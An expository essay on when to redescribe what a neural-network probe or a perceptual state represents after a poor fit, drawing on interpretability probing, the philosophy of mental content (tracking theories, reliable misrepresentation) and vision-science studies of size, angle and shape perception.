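# Redescribing what a representation or probe tracks after a poor fit: principled reinterpretation or ad hoc rescue

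## What is a poor fit, and what can be done about one?

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something in the world around it. Neuroscientists apply the word to patterns of firing in the brain, philosophers to perceptions and beliefs, and computer scientists to the numbers inside a neural network. People in all these fields claim that a particular inner state represents a particular property, such as the presence of a face, the direction of a moving dot, or the presence of a dog. Quite often there turns out to be a *poor fit* between the two, meaning that the state occurs when the property is absent or fails to occur when it is present.

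A researcher who finds a poor fit can say that the state is wrong in the cases that don't fit. Or they can offer a *redescription*, saying that the state was tracking (varying reliably with) a different property all along and only the description was mistaken. Redescription sometimes reveals what a state really represents. It can also let researchers keep a favourite claim whatever the evidence, and it isn't always easy to tell which is happening.

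### Activations and probes

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. The list that a layer computes for one input is an *activation*, and a single position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Training adjusts the network only to improve its outputs, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers in an activation will stand for. So someone who wants to know whether a layer carries information about dogs has to examine its activations.

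The usual tool for looking is a *probe*, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as a classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. The researcher collects pictures, labels each one "dog" or "not dog", runs them through the network and records the activation *h* at a chosen layer. A *linear* probe then computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that activation:

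score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

To fit the probe, the researcher adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the scores are high for pictures of dogs and low for all others. The network does not change. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out pictures, which were not used in the fitting.

The probe can be scored by accuracy, the share of held-out pictures it gets right. But accuracy depends on the cutoff between a "yes" score and a "no" score, so many researchers report AUROC instead. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-dog picture, with ties counting as half. A probe that ranks every dog above every non-dog has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank non-dogs above dogs, but its scores still carry information. Reversing the scores of a probe with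 an AUROC of 0.05 gives one with 0.95. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) follows the common procedure of fitting a separate probe at every layer and picking the layer with the best AUROC.

A good probe score supports a narrower claim than the one people care about. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, points out that it is hard to test directly whether a network has developed a notion of some property and encodes it in order to do its job better. Probing instead tests whether a certain family of functions (such as linear ones), trained in a certain way on a certain dataset, can use the activations to predict the property on held-out examples better than a baseline does. Hewitt compares the network to a camera. One can train a good image classifier on a camera's photographs, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to classify images. The worry is greatest for complicated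 probes, which can do much of the computation themselves, so Hewitt recommends checking how well the same kind of probe learns random labels.

### From "predicts" to "represents"

"A probe predicts dogs from this layer" and "this layer represents dogs" are different claims. The probe may be picking up something that goes along with dogs, such as leads or lawns. Or the layer may contain information about dogs that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

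A fit can fall between good and poor. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, defines three useful terms. A signal is *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it from new inputs of the same kind as those the probe was fitted on. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without refitting, still works on inputs altered in ways that bear on the property. It is *steerable* if the model uses the signal in making decisions, which researchers can test by changing the activation and observing what happens to the output.

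Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find a similar range of usage across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. On the loosest usage, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. This is harmless for many purposes, but it leaves no room for error. If a state represents dogs just by correlating with them, the correlation can be strong or weak, but the state can't misrepresent anything. A state that correlates weakly with dogs may also correlate strongly with something else, in which case it represents both.

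To speak of error one needs the notion of *content*. The contents of a bucket are the things inside it, whereas the contents of a newspaper are what its stories report. The comparison comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Contents of Perception*, and it is the newspaper sense that matters here. On an influential view, the content of an experience is the set of conditions under which the experience is accurate. Suppose a fish looks blue to someone and is in fact red. Most people would say that the experience is inaccurate, and that it would have been accurate had the fish been blue. That is already a statement of its content. (Not every philosopher accepts this. Some hold that an experience is a raw feeling, or just a stretch of the world presented to somebody, and that only the judgements people go on to make can be right or wrong.)

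A representation's content is distinct from the state that carries it, which philosophers call the *vehicle*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a neuron or a direction among the activations and sometimes a curve or a dog's snout in the picture. The distinction matters here because redescription changes the content but not the vehicle. The unit still fires on the same pictures, but the condition for its being accurate is different, and so are the occasions that count as errors.

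### Ninety dogs and forty wolves

In an invented example, a researcher labels a unit in an image network "dog". The unit might be a single neuron, or the output of a linear probe that "fires" when its score passes a cut-off. The researcher tests it on new pictures, and it fires on 90 of 100 dogs, 40 of 100 wolves and none of 100 cats.

Taken as a dog detector, the unit is right on 250 of the 300 pictures, or 83%. Its AUROC is 0.95 for dogs against cats but only 0.75 for dogs against wolves. These figures count ties as half, and there are many ties because the unit either fires or doesn't. A researcher who had tested it only on dogs and cats would have reported an excellent dog detector. The problem is worse if the unit is a probe fitted only on dogs and cats, because "dog" and "member of the dog family" then applied to exactly the same training pictures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu,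 2026) calls such complete agreement between candidate labels *perfect aliasing*. Nothing in the fitting could have favoured one label over the other, and the wolves are the first pictures on which the two labels differ.

There are four things the researcher can now do.

One response is to **blame the data or the probe**. Many of the examples labelled "wolf" may be huskies. The cut-off may be too low, or the layer may separate dogs from wolves well but in a way that a weighted sum can't detect. This response is often fair. Baker and colleagues observe that a decoding experiment tests two hypotheses together, one about what information is present and one about its format, so a failure doesn't show which is false.

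**One option is to count the wolf responses as errors.** On this reading, the unit represents dogs, and on 40 occasions it misrepresented a wolf as a dog. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a state that dogs normally set off and that a horse sets off in poor light. It is natural to call the response to the horse a mistake, but the state could instead have meant "dog, or horse in poor light" from the start. Philosophers call the problem of explaining why it is a mistake the disjunction problem, and correlations alone do not solve it. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a region of the human brain that responds to faces. Suppose it responded in just the same way to electrical sockets that look like faces. One could say that it represents "face or face-like object" and is always right. Saying that it gets sockets wrong requires an assumption about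 what the region is for, such as recognising other people.

The researcher can **redescribe the content** and say that the unit never represented dogs as such. The first candidate, "dog or wolf", fits worse than "dog". The 40 false alarms disappear, but the 60 wolves on which the unit didn't fire become misses, so mismatches rise from 50 to 70. "Dog-like shape" looks more promising. It can divide the wolves, since some look a lot like dogs in some photographs and others don't, and it may also account for the ten missed dogs if they were curled up asleep. But the value of this description depends on who decides which pictures show a dog-like shape. If people who have never seen the unit's responses sort the pictures, and their sorting agrees with those responses, the researcher has learned something. If the researcher settles the doubtful pictures by checking whether the unit fired, the fit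 will be perfect but uninformative.

The researcher can **withdraw the claim** that the unit represents dogs and still report that dogs are partly decodable from it. The unit may not represent anything that deserves a name. Single neurons often respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, which Barez and colleagues discuss as *polysemanticity*.

The results permit every one of these. They record what was in each picture, according to a label, and whether the unit fired. They do not record what the firing meant, or what would have counted as a malfunction, or whether the label was any good. Each response supplies one of those missing pieces. (They also mix. Twelve of the wolves might be huskies, with 28 real wolves left over to argue about.)

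The responses come apart on new pictures, provided that the researcher spells them out far enough to say something definite:

| What the researcher says | Foxes | Dogs in odd poses | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels were bad: many "wolves" were huskies | Almost never fires | Fires about as often as on other dogs | Almost never fires on wolves from a wildlife park |
| The unit represents dogs and makes errors in poor light | Fires on a few, mostly in dim pictures | Fires if the light is good | Wolf responses mostly vanish in clear daylight |
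| The unit represents dog-like shape | Fires on those that independent judges call dog-shaped | Mostly silent | Fires on statues and silhouettes of dogs |
| The unit represents no single property | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Any description that suits one batch of pictures fails on the next |

Calling those cases errors predicts nothing about foxes until someone proposes a cause for the errors. Without one, a researcher can call every fox that activates the unit another error and never have to give up the label "dog". Redescription can also be adjusted to fit each new case. If the unit turns out to fire on curled-up dogs after all, the researcher can say it was tracking dog-like fur, and if it fires on a bearskin rug, that it was tracking fur in general.

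Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) find a similar problem in the research literature in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space, but its popular form claims only that *some* features are represented this way. They argue that counterexamples can't refute this version because "post hoc redefinition of features" can always accommodate them. They would require researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset, and to say whether they are claiming that the network forms the representation or that it uses it.

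That is good practice, and it would stop the slide from dogs to rugs, or at least make each step count as a new claim. But it doesn't tell the researcher what to do about the wolves. The label "dog" was a guess, perhaps made after looking at a few dozen pictures, and there is no reason why first guesses about the inside of a neural network should be right. Insisting on "dog" and writing off 40 wolves as errors might be the more stubborn choice. Still, the claim that the unit was tracking dog-like shape all along needs more support than the 40 wolves, since one would also expect them if the labels or the light were bad, or if the unit represented nothing in particular.

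## Is a state that never matches its assigned property wrong, or wrongly described?

The unit labelled "dog" fired on most dogs, so the label had some basis. Suppose a different unit, also labelled "dog", fires on every wolf and never on a dog. We would relabel it "wolf" rather than call it a dog detector that is wrong every time.

Some philosophers say that human colour experience is always wrong, though it would be odd to say this of the unit. On their view, nothing has colours of the kind that people see. A ripe tomato reflects some wavelengths of light more than others, but it lacks the simple redness it appears to have. One could instead say that experiences of red represented a way of reflecting light all along. Which description is right depends on what gives a state its content.

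### Choosing the conditions that fix content

According to one popular family of theories, a state represents a property by tracking it. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, calls these *tracking theories* and counts the philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Jerry Fodor among their main developers.

Tracking is too common to be enough for representation. A migrating bird steers by the Earth's magnetic field, so a state in its brain may track geomagnetic south and, because the two go together, Florida as well. The state presumably doesn't represent everything it tracks. If mental states did, the disjunction problem would also return. Someone who thought "kangaroo" on seeing a wallaby would have been thinking "kangaroo or wallaby", and so would have been right.

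Tracking theorists therefore hold that a state gets its content in certain conditions and can be wrong in others. They disagree about which conditions fix the content.

In Dretske's 1988 version, learning gives a state its function. An animal has an internal state that is sensitive to some feature of its surroundings. When the state leads to behaviour that brings a reward, the reward strengthens the link between state and behaviour, and the state acquires the function of indicating that feature. By 1995 Dretske also allowed evolution to confer such functions.

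Millikan relies on evolution, and looks for the conditions that made a state useful to an organism's ancestors. Beavers slap the water with their tails, and other beavers take cover. Taking cover helped their ancestors when there was danger about, so a slap represents danger at that place and time, even if a nervous beaver slaps at nothing. Theories of this type go by the name of *teleosemantics*. (Millikan's own version gives a special role to the systems that use a state, as opposed to those that produce it.)

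Fodor's account does not rely on history. Cows cause people to think "cow", but a fat horse in the distance sometimes does too. Fodor proposes that the horse's link to the thought depends on the cow's. If cows didn't cause the thought, horses wouldn't either, but cows would still cause it if horses didn't. He calls this one-way relation *asymmetric dependence* and concludes from it that the thought represents cows.

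All of them can explain how someone might occasionally take a horse for a cow.

### Reliable and wrong

Mendelovici's objection concerns persistent errors. She starts from a distinction in statistics. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if it measures what its designers want it to measure. People who retake the SAT, an American college admissions test, tend to get similar scores, so the test is reliable. Some critics claim that it predicts success in college poorly, which would make it invalid. Even then the scores would track something, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income.

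A mental state could be like that too. In Mendelovici's definition, a state R *reliably misrepresents* a property P if

1. R represents things as having P,
2. most or all of those things do not have P, and
3. R misrepresents things as having P in the same kinds of circumstances on different occasions.

A hallucination usually fails the third condition, because nothing in the surroundings regularly triggers it. Illusions do have regular triggers, but they occur in systems that otherwise get most things right.

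Being wrong in this way can be harmless. A driver whose car always looks red can find it in a car park by scanning for red, whether or not anything is really red. If sugary foods taste sweet and many poisonous ones taste bitter, people will tend to eat the right things, even if sweetness and bitterness are not properties of food. The tastes only have to differ from each other and stay the same from one meal to the next.

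This usefulness is a problem for tracking theories. Suppose that R represents P but always tracks a different property, Q. Because R is regular, it is probably useful to its owner and was probably useful to the owner's ancestors. It probably also has a strong causal link to Q. Tracking theories hold that a state represents what it tracks under one or another of these conditions. Since R tracks Q under all of them, these theories imply that R represents Q and is accurate, contrary to the supposition.

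Two replies are available, though Mendelovici thinks them contrived. A teleosemanticist can say that perhaps our ancestors' world was coloured and has since lost its colours, so that our colour experiences now misrepresent it. But the error wouldn't last, because natural selection would act on what the experiences track now, and their content would shift to match. Fodor can say that a law links colours to colour experiences even though there are no colours, and that the link between reflected light and those experiences depends on this law. But there is no reason apart from his theory to think such a law exists.

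Mendelovici argues that tracking theories allow a state to be wrong only when something else has gone wrong too. The state may have occurred in unhelpful conditions, in surroundings unlike those of its owner's ancestors, or through a weak and dependent causal link. She calls these *nonsemantic defects*. Reliable misrepresentation without any such defect is what she calls a *clean case*, which tracking theories cannot allow.

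Tracking theorists therefore treat irregular and regular mismatches in opposite ways. If an animal occasionally mistakes a wolf for a dog in bad light, that is an error. If it responds the same way to every wolf, even in good light, and benefits from doing so, a tracking theorist finds no defect and has to change the description of what the state represents rather than call the response an error.

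Mendelovici expects a tracking theorist to be content with this and to say of any supposed clean case that the state represents what it tracks. That reply can be given in every case, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. It also rests on the assumption that what a state tracks is the only evidence about what it represents. Mendelovici thinks there is other evidence, from introspection, behaviour and the brain. Without such evidence, the theory that representation is tracking would be little more than a tautology.

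Mendelovici's example of behavioural evidence is the feeling of heaviness. People can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by lifting it, so the feeling is reliable. They may also infer, wrongly, that the dictionary would be hard to lift on the Moon. This inference makes more sense if the feeling represents heaviness as a property of the dictionary itself than if it represents what it tracks, which is a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. She doesn't insist that this account of heaviness is right, only that a theory of representation shouldn't rule it out beforehand.

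Nothing like the Moon inference counts against relabelling the wolf unit. The only support for the label "dog" was that someone had written it down. If the unit's firing regularly led the network to answer "dog", the relabelling would be open to dispute.

### Artiga's reply

Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, defends teleosemantics, first by showing how much regular error the theory allows. Fine hairs at the rear of a cockroach respond to moving air, and a strong enough puff triggers neurons that make the animal run. On Artiga's account, the neurons' activity represents a predator because the mechanism evolved to help cockroaches escape predators. But most of the puffs probably come from something harmless. Natural selection can favor a mechanism that produces many false alarms when missing a single predator can be fatal.

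The cockroach seems to fit Mendelovici's earlier definition of reliable misrepresentation, which required only that "most or all" of the things represented lack the property. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, accepts the correction and requires that all of them lack it.

Teleosemantics can also handle some of these stricter cases. Toads snap at small, long things that move in the direction of their length. A toad raised in a laboratory where the only such things are food pellets will misrepresent pellets as flies all its life, because its ancestors ate flies. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical one surrounded by small circles. Artiga treats this state as a by-product of a size-representing system that evolved because it is usually right.

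The remaining case is one in which Q explains why a state evolved but the state represents P. Artiga agrees that teleosemantics rules this out but denies that this is a problem. If a state represents whatever explains its selection, then a state whose selection is explained by Q must represent Q. Ruling out the case only restates the theory, and every theory rules out the cases that would contradict it.

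Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable even if it follows directly. She thinks this one is, because it makes it too easy to prove that colours exist. People have useful experiences of red, and on a tracking theory it follows that something has been red, without anyone having to examine an object. Artiga accepts the inference but says that its first step is harder to establish than it seems, because science, not introspection, has to determine which property an experience of red represents. If science found that colour experiences had never tracked anything, he would conclude that they are not representations at all, and so could not be wrong. Since they do track how surfaces reflect light, it is more likely that we would redescribe what they represent.

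Mendelovici and Artiga disagree about whether anyone can know what a state represents without first finding out what it tracks. Introspection doesn't settle the disagreement, but behavioural evidence is more promising. Artiga allows that behavioural or neurological evidence could count against teleosemantics, and observes that Mendelovici had not produced any.

### Thirty degrees that look like thirty-three

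Rubner (2023), in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, looks for such evidence in vision experiments, including a set on angles by Nundy and colleagues (2000). In one of their tests, people saw an angle and a separate line, and rotated the line until it seemed to continue one arm of the angle. Someone who sees the angle as too wide or too narrow will set the line to one side of the arm's true direction. Nobody had to estimate degrees, so the results don't depend on how well people can do that. On average, acute angles looked slightly too large and obtuse ones slightly too small. An angle of 30° looked like about 33°, and one of 150° like about 147°.

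Rubner concludes that the state that represents an angle as 33° normally comes from angles of 30°. An actual angle of 33° produces a different state, which represents the angle as 36°.

The other case concerns the aspect ratio of an ellipse, which is its height divided by its width. In *Misperception of aspect ratio in binocularly viewed surfaces*, Hibbard, Goutcher and colleagues (2012) showed people an elliptical patch of 1,000 red dots on a screen. Goggles gave each eye a slightly different picture, so that the patch looked like a flat disc, either facing the viewer or slanting by up to 60°. The height stayed fixed, and people moved a mouse to change the width until the disc looked circular. They did this 30 times at each of 13 slants. When the disc faced them squarely, every person settled on a shape wider than it was tall. The figure of 0.87 is the average aspect ratio that looks circular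 in a disc with no slant, estimated from a curve fitted to all the settings.

If the "33°" state simply represented 30° and the "circular" state an aspect ratio of 0.87, nobody would have been wrong, but then the line in the angle experiment should have gone in the right place. The ellipse has an equivalent of the Moon inference, because someone who sees a shape as circular will expect it to look the same after a quarter turn. But an ellipse of 0.87 turned on its side has an aspect ratio of 1.15, and with the same bias in favour of height it should look about a third taller than it is wide. Misjudged angles can also have practical consequences. *The impact of surgeons' visual angle misperception on acetabular cup positioning accuracy* reports that all the surgeons studied misjudged angles and that hip implants ended up at unintended angles, so it would be unreasonable to say that the surgeons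 had seen the angles correctly. The senior surgeons' results were less scattered than those of their juniors, but on average just as far off.

These are errors, then, but Rubner's claim that the states *never* match in normal conditions is too strong. He takes Hibbard and colleagues to have found that a true circle doesn't look circular at any slant. They actually found that a picture with an aspect ratio of 1 *on the screen* never looked like a circular disc. A circular disc that slants away from the viewer makes a flattened picture, and at large slants people erred in the opposite direction, underestimating the disc's height. On the fitted curve, the errors cancel at a slant of about 38°, so a true circle does look circular at that slant, which is a normal one for a plate.

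The results for angles are averages, and judgements vary from trial to trial. On Rubner's definition, angles of 33° correlate with the "33°" state if they make it at all more likely, which they might easily do by producing it occasionally. The direction of the error also varies. Kitaoka and Ishihara (2000), in *Three elemental illusions determine the Zöllner illusion*, found a type of figure in which acute angles between 36° and 83° look too small.

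A weaker claim still causes difficulty. The "33°" state represents 33° but matches 30° angles better. Fodor needs a law by which 33° angles cause the state, but the experiments suggest that they ordinarily cause a different state. A teleosemanticist has to say that the state has the function of carrying information about 33° angles, a function it seldom or never performs. The teleosemanticist can't blame a change of surroundings either, because the leading explanation of these errors is that vision has adapted to the surroundings it has always had. Artiga might call the state a by-product, as he does with the Ebbinghaus illusion. Rubner objects that this doesn't explain how a by-product comes to represent 33° rather than some other angle.

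### How wide can the margin be?

Rubner wants to repair tracking theories and not to replace them. His amendment lets a state R represent a property F while tracking a slightly different property G, and adds two conditions to whatever the original theory requires. The first is that F and G are values of the same magnitude, such as two angles or two aspect ratios, and that they differ by no more than a margin of error *m*:

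|*F* − *G*| ≤ *m*

The second is that something explains, without relying on the notion of representation, why G goes with a state that represents F. In the teleosemantic version, the state's function is to carry information about things that are approximately F, which it can do well even if it is always slightly off. If F and G are the same, the amended theory reduces to the original.

Rubner sets the margin at 3° for angles and about 0.15 for aspect ratios. The ellipse passes, since 1 − 0.87 is 0.13. But 3° is the largest error that Nundy and colleagues found. Had they found errors of 20°, the same procedure would have given a margin of 20°, and the angles would still have passed. The 0.15 margin is somewhat better justified because it comes from separate research on lines, which look up to 15% longer in some directions than in others, so the ellipses could in principle have failed.

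A margin doesn't pick out a content, either. An angle of 30° is within 3° of 33°, but it is also within 3° of 28° and 31°, and nothing in the first condition favours one over the others. Rubner discusses a version of this worry and suggests replacing the single margin with a curve that gives the error for each angle. For a physical angle *x*, the error in degrees is roughly

3 sin(2*x* + 0.6 sin 2*x*)

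with the inner sine term in radians. The formula gives an error of 3° for an angle of 30° and no error for a right angle, as it should. But to draw the curve, one must already know that an angle of 30° looks like 33°. Someone who thought that it looked like 40° could draw another curve and satisfy the condition just as well. It is the misplaced line in the experiment that shows they would be mistaken, and the amended theory has to take that result from the experiment. This is the kind of independent evidence about content that Mendelovici said there must be.

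Because F and G must belong to the same magnitude, a colour cannot be treated as an approximate angle. The amendment also doesn't apply to the wolf case, because there is no agreed scale for measuring how far a wolf is from being a dog.

The second condition is a better safeguard, because an explanation can turn out to be false. Rubner's explanation comes from Howe and Purves. Much of what people see lies on the ground, and a line on the ground that runs away from the viewer makes a short, nearly vertical line in the eye. A vertical line in the eye therefore tends to come from a longer object than a horizontal line of the same length, and vision compensates by adding some height. It adds height even to a disc that faces the viewer and so isn't foreshortened.

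Hibbard and colleagues had already tested a simple form of this idea, in which the added height comes from an assumption that surfaces slope away. If so, good evidence about a disc's actual slant should cancel the assumption, and at some slant a picture with an aspect ratio of 1 should look like a circle facing the viewer. They found no such slant. Rubner and Singh (2024), in *A Two-Tiered Model of the Perception of Aspect Ratio*, agree that the simple explanation fails. They propose that vision works in two stages. The first stretches heights in a way that information about slant cannot correct, and the second combines the stretched shape with that information. They designed this model to fit results that were already known, so it has little support yet. But unlike a margin copied from the data, the earlier explanation made a prediction that could fail.

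Mendelovici would probably say that Rubner has repaired the theories for the wrong cases. Her 2016 paper separates illusions within a mostly accurate system from cases like colour, where (if there are no colours) every representation in the system is false. Rubner's cases are of the first kind, since vision gets angles nearly right and, on his curve, puts them in the right order. He considers a similar objection and calls it a dispute about words, because his cases cause trouble for tracking theories however the cases are labelled. That seems fair. But his amendment doesn't help with colour, which he sets aside as possibly needing separate treatment. There is no scale on which a way of reflecting light comes within 3°, or any other margin, of simple redness. A tracking theorist who accepts the amendment can admit that people see angles slightly wrongly, but still has to say either that the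 tomato is just as it looks or that its looking red doesn't represent anything.

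## How have philosophers redescribed what vision represents?

Rubner accepts that people see angles and ellipses slightly wrong, and adjusts the theory of content to allow for the error. Another option is to keep the theory and change the property that vision is said to represent. If vision seems to get true size or true colour wrong nearly all the time, perhaps it represents a different property, and does so accurately.

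Philosophers have redescribed what vision represents in the cases of size, shape and colour. Their proposals differ in whether one can specify the new property without consulting the experiences it has to fit, and in whether perception can still be wrong about it.

### Cylinders near and far

Much of the evidence for widespread error concerns depth. In *Systematic distortions of shape from stereopsis*, Johnston (1991) showed people random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of dot patterns, one for each eye, in which small differences between the patterns (*disparities*) make a surface stand out in depth. The surface was a cylinder, and Johnston measured how deep it had to be for its cross-section to look circular. This depth depended on the viewing distance. At 53.5 cm, the cylinder that looked circular was actually flattened in depth. At 107 cm it was nearly circular, and at 214 cm it was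 stretched in depth. A truly circular cylinder therefore looks too deep close up and too flat from farther away.

Johnston blames a wrong estimate of distance. The same disparity can come from a shallow object nearby or a deep one far away, so vision needs some value for the distance before it can arrive at a depth. The depth it arrives at grows with the square of that value, whereas the width grows only in proportion to it. For small objects this gives

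apparent depth ÷ apparent width = (true depth ÷ true width) × (assumed distance ÷ true distance)

As an invented example, suppose vision treated the nearest cylinder, at 53.5 cm, as 80 cm away and the farthest, at 214 cm, as 160 cm away. A circular cylinder would then look about 1.5 times as deep as it is wide at the nearest distance, and only 0.75 times as deep at the farthest. Linton (2024) rejects explanations of this type and argues that the depth people see in stereo is simply a function of the disparities on the retina. Both sides agree that the distortions occur but disagree about their cause.

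It is less clear how far these findings extend to ordinary seeing. Johnston, Cumming and Landy (1994), in *Integration of Stereopsis and Motion Shape Cues*, found no distortion when people had information from both motion and stereo, as they usually do in everyday scenes. But Scarfe and Hibbard (2006), in *Disparity-defined objects moving in depth do not elicit three-dimensional shape constancy*, found that movement towards or away from the viewer doesn't remove the distortion. *Systematic Distortion of Perceived Three-Dimensional Structure From Motion and Binocular Stereopsis* reports that the shape people judge from motion changes with the object's orientation.

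In *Perceptual Experience*, the philosopher Christopher Hill (2022) collects further evidence from tasks without stereograms. Hill reports that Jack Loomis had people adjust a line running away from them until it looked as long as a line lying across their view, and they made it 50% to 90% too long. Carl Granrud found that children aged 5 to 10 tend to underestimate an object's size by 10% at 6.1 metres and by 16% at 61 metres. Fulvio Domini and colleagues found that people who reach for an object by binocular vision alone usually stop at the wrong distance, with their fingers the wrong width apart. People normally succeed because they correct the movement late, by sight and touch. So even if Johnston's distortion is rare outside the laboratory, mistakes about true distance and size are common.

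### Between the visual angle and the true size

Hill argues that if visual experience represented true sizes and shapes, it would almost always be inaccurate, and that no leading theory of representation allows for error that frequent. He concludes that visual experience represents something else.

To find out what visual experience represents, he asks the reader to picture two people of about the same height on a street, one 15 feet away and the other 30. The farther person takes up half the *visual angle*, which is the angle between lines from the eye to the top and bottom of an object. That person looks smaller, but much more than half as tall, so experience doesn't seem to represent visual angle. It doesn't seem to represent true height either, or the two people would look equally tall.

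True height depends on the visual angle *v* and the distance *d*:

true height = 2*d* tan(*v*/2)

This gives the same value at every distance, because *v* shrinks as *d* grows. Hill proposes that vision computes a different function, F(*v*, *d*), whose values also shrink with distance, but more slowly than the visual angle does. He calls the result an object's *Thouless size* relative to a viewpoint, after the psychologist R. H. Thouless, who in 1931 described apparent size as a compromise between the changing retinal image and the unchanging real size.

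Hill gives no formula for F, but an index that Thouless devised will serve as an example. Elner and Wright (2014), in *Phenomenal Regression to the Real Object in Physical and Virtual Worlds*, state it as

index = (log P − log S) ÷ (log R − log S)

R is the real size of an object. S is the size that something at a chosen nearer distance would need to fill the same visual angle. P is the size, at that nearer distance, that looks equal to the object. The index is 0 if people match visual angles exactly and 1 if they match true sizes.

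Take a person 180 cm tall who stands 10 metres away, and compare them with figures at 5 metres. R is 180 cm. A figure at 5 metres would fill the same visual angle (about 10.3°) if it were 90 cm tall, so S is 90 cm. With an index of 0.6, P comes to 90 × 2^0.6, or about 136 cm. If the person walks back to 20 metres, S falls to 45 cm and P to about 103 cm. One function that yields these figures, with distances and sizes in metres, is

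F(*v*, *d*) = 2*d* tan(*v*/2) × (5/*d*)^0.4

As a person walks from 10 metres away to 20, their true height stays the same, their visual angle halves, and their Thouless size falls by about a quarter.

If F is the function that vision computes, then an experience that attributes the value 136 to the person at 10 metres is accurate, because the person really has that Thouless size relative to that viewpoint, just as they have a visual angle of 10.3°. Ramm (2020), in *Experiments in Visual Perspective*, had doubted that a blend of visual angle and depth information corresponds to anything outside the mind. Hill replies to worries of this kind that a function's values don't depend on whoever computes them, just as sums would be the same without calculators.

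That seems right, but it means that every exponent between 0 and 1 defines a Thouless size, and the person at 10 metres has all of them. Hill needs a reason to think that experience represents any of them.

If experience represented a distant mountain range as objectively tiny, walkers who trusted their eyes would expect to cross it easily. Instead, they judge correctly that the mountains are large. Hill finds it more natural to suppose that they start from an accurate experience of how the mountains appear from there than from a false one of how big they are. Ramm, who draws a different conclusion, provides some evidence that an object can look larger than its visual angle suggests but smaller than it really is. Ramm stood 30 cm from a mirror, traced the outline of the reflected head on the glass, and stepped to one side. The reflection now looked perhaps a third larger than the outline,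 though the two had the same visual angle, but still smaller than a drawing of the head at its true size. A distant window traced on a pane of glass also looked larger than its outline, until Ramm closed one eye.

So the general idea of a compromise has independent support, and Thouless proposed it decades before most of the experiments that Hill cites. The exact values of F have weaker support. Elner and Wright note that the index differs from person to person and approaches zero as experimenters remove depth cues. They also stress that Thouless asked people to match *perspective* sizes, so an intermediate match may be a failed attempt to judge a visual angle. Hill also defines F as whatever function a certain mechanism in the visual system computes, so an unexpected response would change our view of F without counting against the claim that experience represents it.

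Johnston's result doesn't fit a compromise between the retinal image and the true shape. The retinal image of a cylinder is flat, so a compromise should make the cylinder look too flat. It does at 214 cm, but at 53.5 cm it looks too deep. Hill allows for other kinds of influence, and cites evidence that vision multiplies the angle at which one looks down at a point on the ground by about 1.5. This is quite reasonable as psychology, but if F can be any function of quantities that depend on the viewpoint, the theory no longer predicts which way appearances will depart from the truth.

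Whether an experience can be *wrong* about Thouless size depends on what *d* stands for. If *d* is the actual distance, someone misled about the distance can misperceive the Thouless size. If *d* is whatever information about distance the visual system is using, being misled about the distance does not cause this error. Hill's phrase, "information pertinent to the distance", permits either reading.

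### Attention and the Jastrow illusion

In *Hill on perceptual relativity and perceptual error*, Green (2024) doubts that the redescription was much needed. Vision scientists explain a great deal by supposing that vision represents true shapes and sizes. If no current theory of content can accommodate the errors this implies, Green thinks the theories should change.

Hill's account also moves the errors from experience to judgement without removing them. He agrees that people's judgements concern true size and shape, and holds that people reach them from Thouless properties with the help of learned rules, memory and practice at tasks like throwing. But the experiments show that these judgements are often wrong, and a theory that forbids pervasive error has to explain how they get their content too.

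Green's more damaging objection is that objects look slightly larger when people attend to them. Attention changes neither the visual angle nor the distance, so if an object has one Thouless size from each viewpoint, that size stays the same while the apparent size changes. People would then regularly misperceive either the things they attend to or everything else, which is the kind of error Hill wanted to avoid.

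Hill discusses a similar effect with contrast, which Marisa Carrasco discovered. A striped patch with 22% contrast seems to have the same contrast as a 28% patch if people attend only to the first. Hill suggests that vision computes one function with attention and another without, and that different functions can give the same output for different inputs, as 2*x* and 4*y* are both 8 when *x* is 4 and *y* is 2. On this view, the two patches share a property that depends on the viewpoint, and seeing them as alike involves no mistake.

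Applied to size, this means that every object has many Thouless sizes from a single viewpoint, and attention selects which of them experience represents. Green takes this to be the most charitable reading of Hill, but argues that it wrongly counts some illusions as accurate. In the Jastrow illusion, two identical curved strips lie one above the other, and one looks larger. If both strips have many Thouless sizes, the strip that looks larger very probably has a Thouless size greater than one of the other strip's. On this reading, the experience attributes those two sizes to the strips, so it is accurate and not an illusion.

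Counting only the functions that the visual system really computes would not help if, as is presumably the case, the Jastrow illusion results from something the system really computes. One could instead add attention as a third input to F, then adaptation as a fourth, and so on. Each input would be added after researchers discovered that it affects how things look, and adding it would remove the errors it had seemed to cause.

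Hill could accept that experience is never wrong about size and say that people go wrong only when they judge that one strip really is larger. Green points out that this would be awkward for someone who thinks that experience consists in representing the world. Illusions are among the main reasons to hold that view and to reject naive realism, the view that seeing an object is simply being in direct contact with it. A long list of properties that perception never gets wrong would help naive realists.

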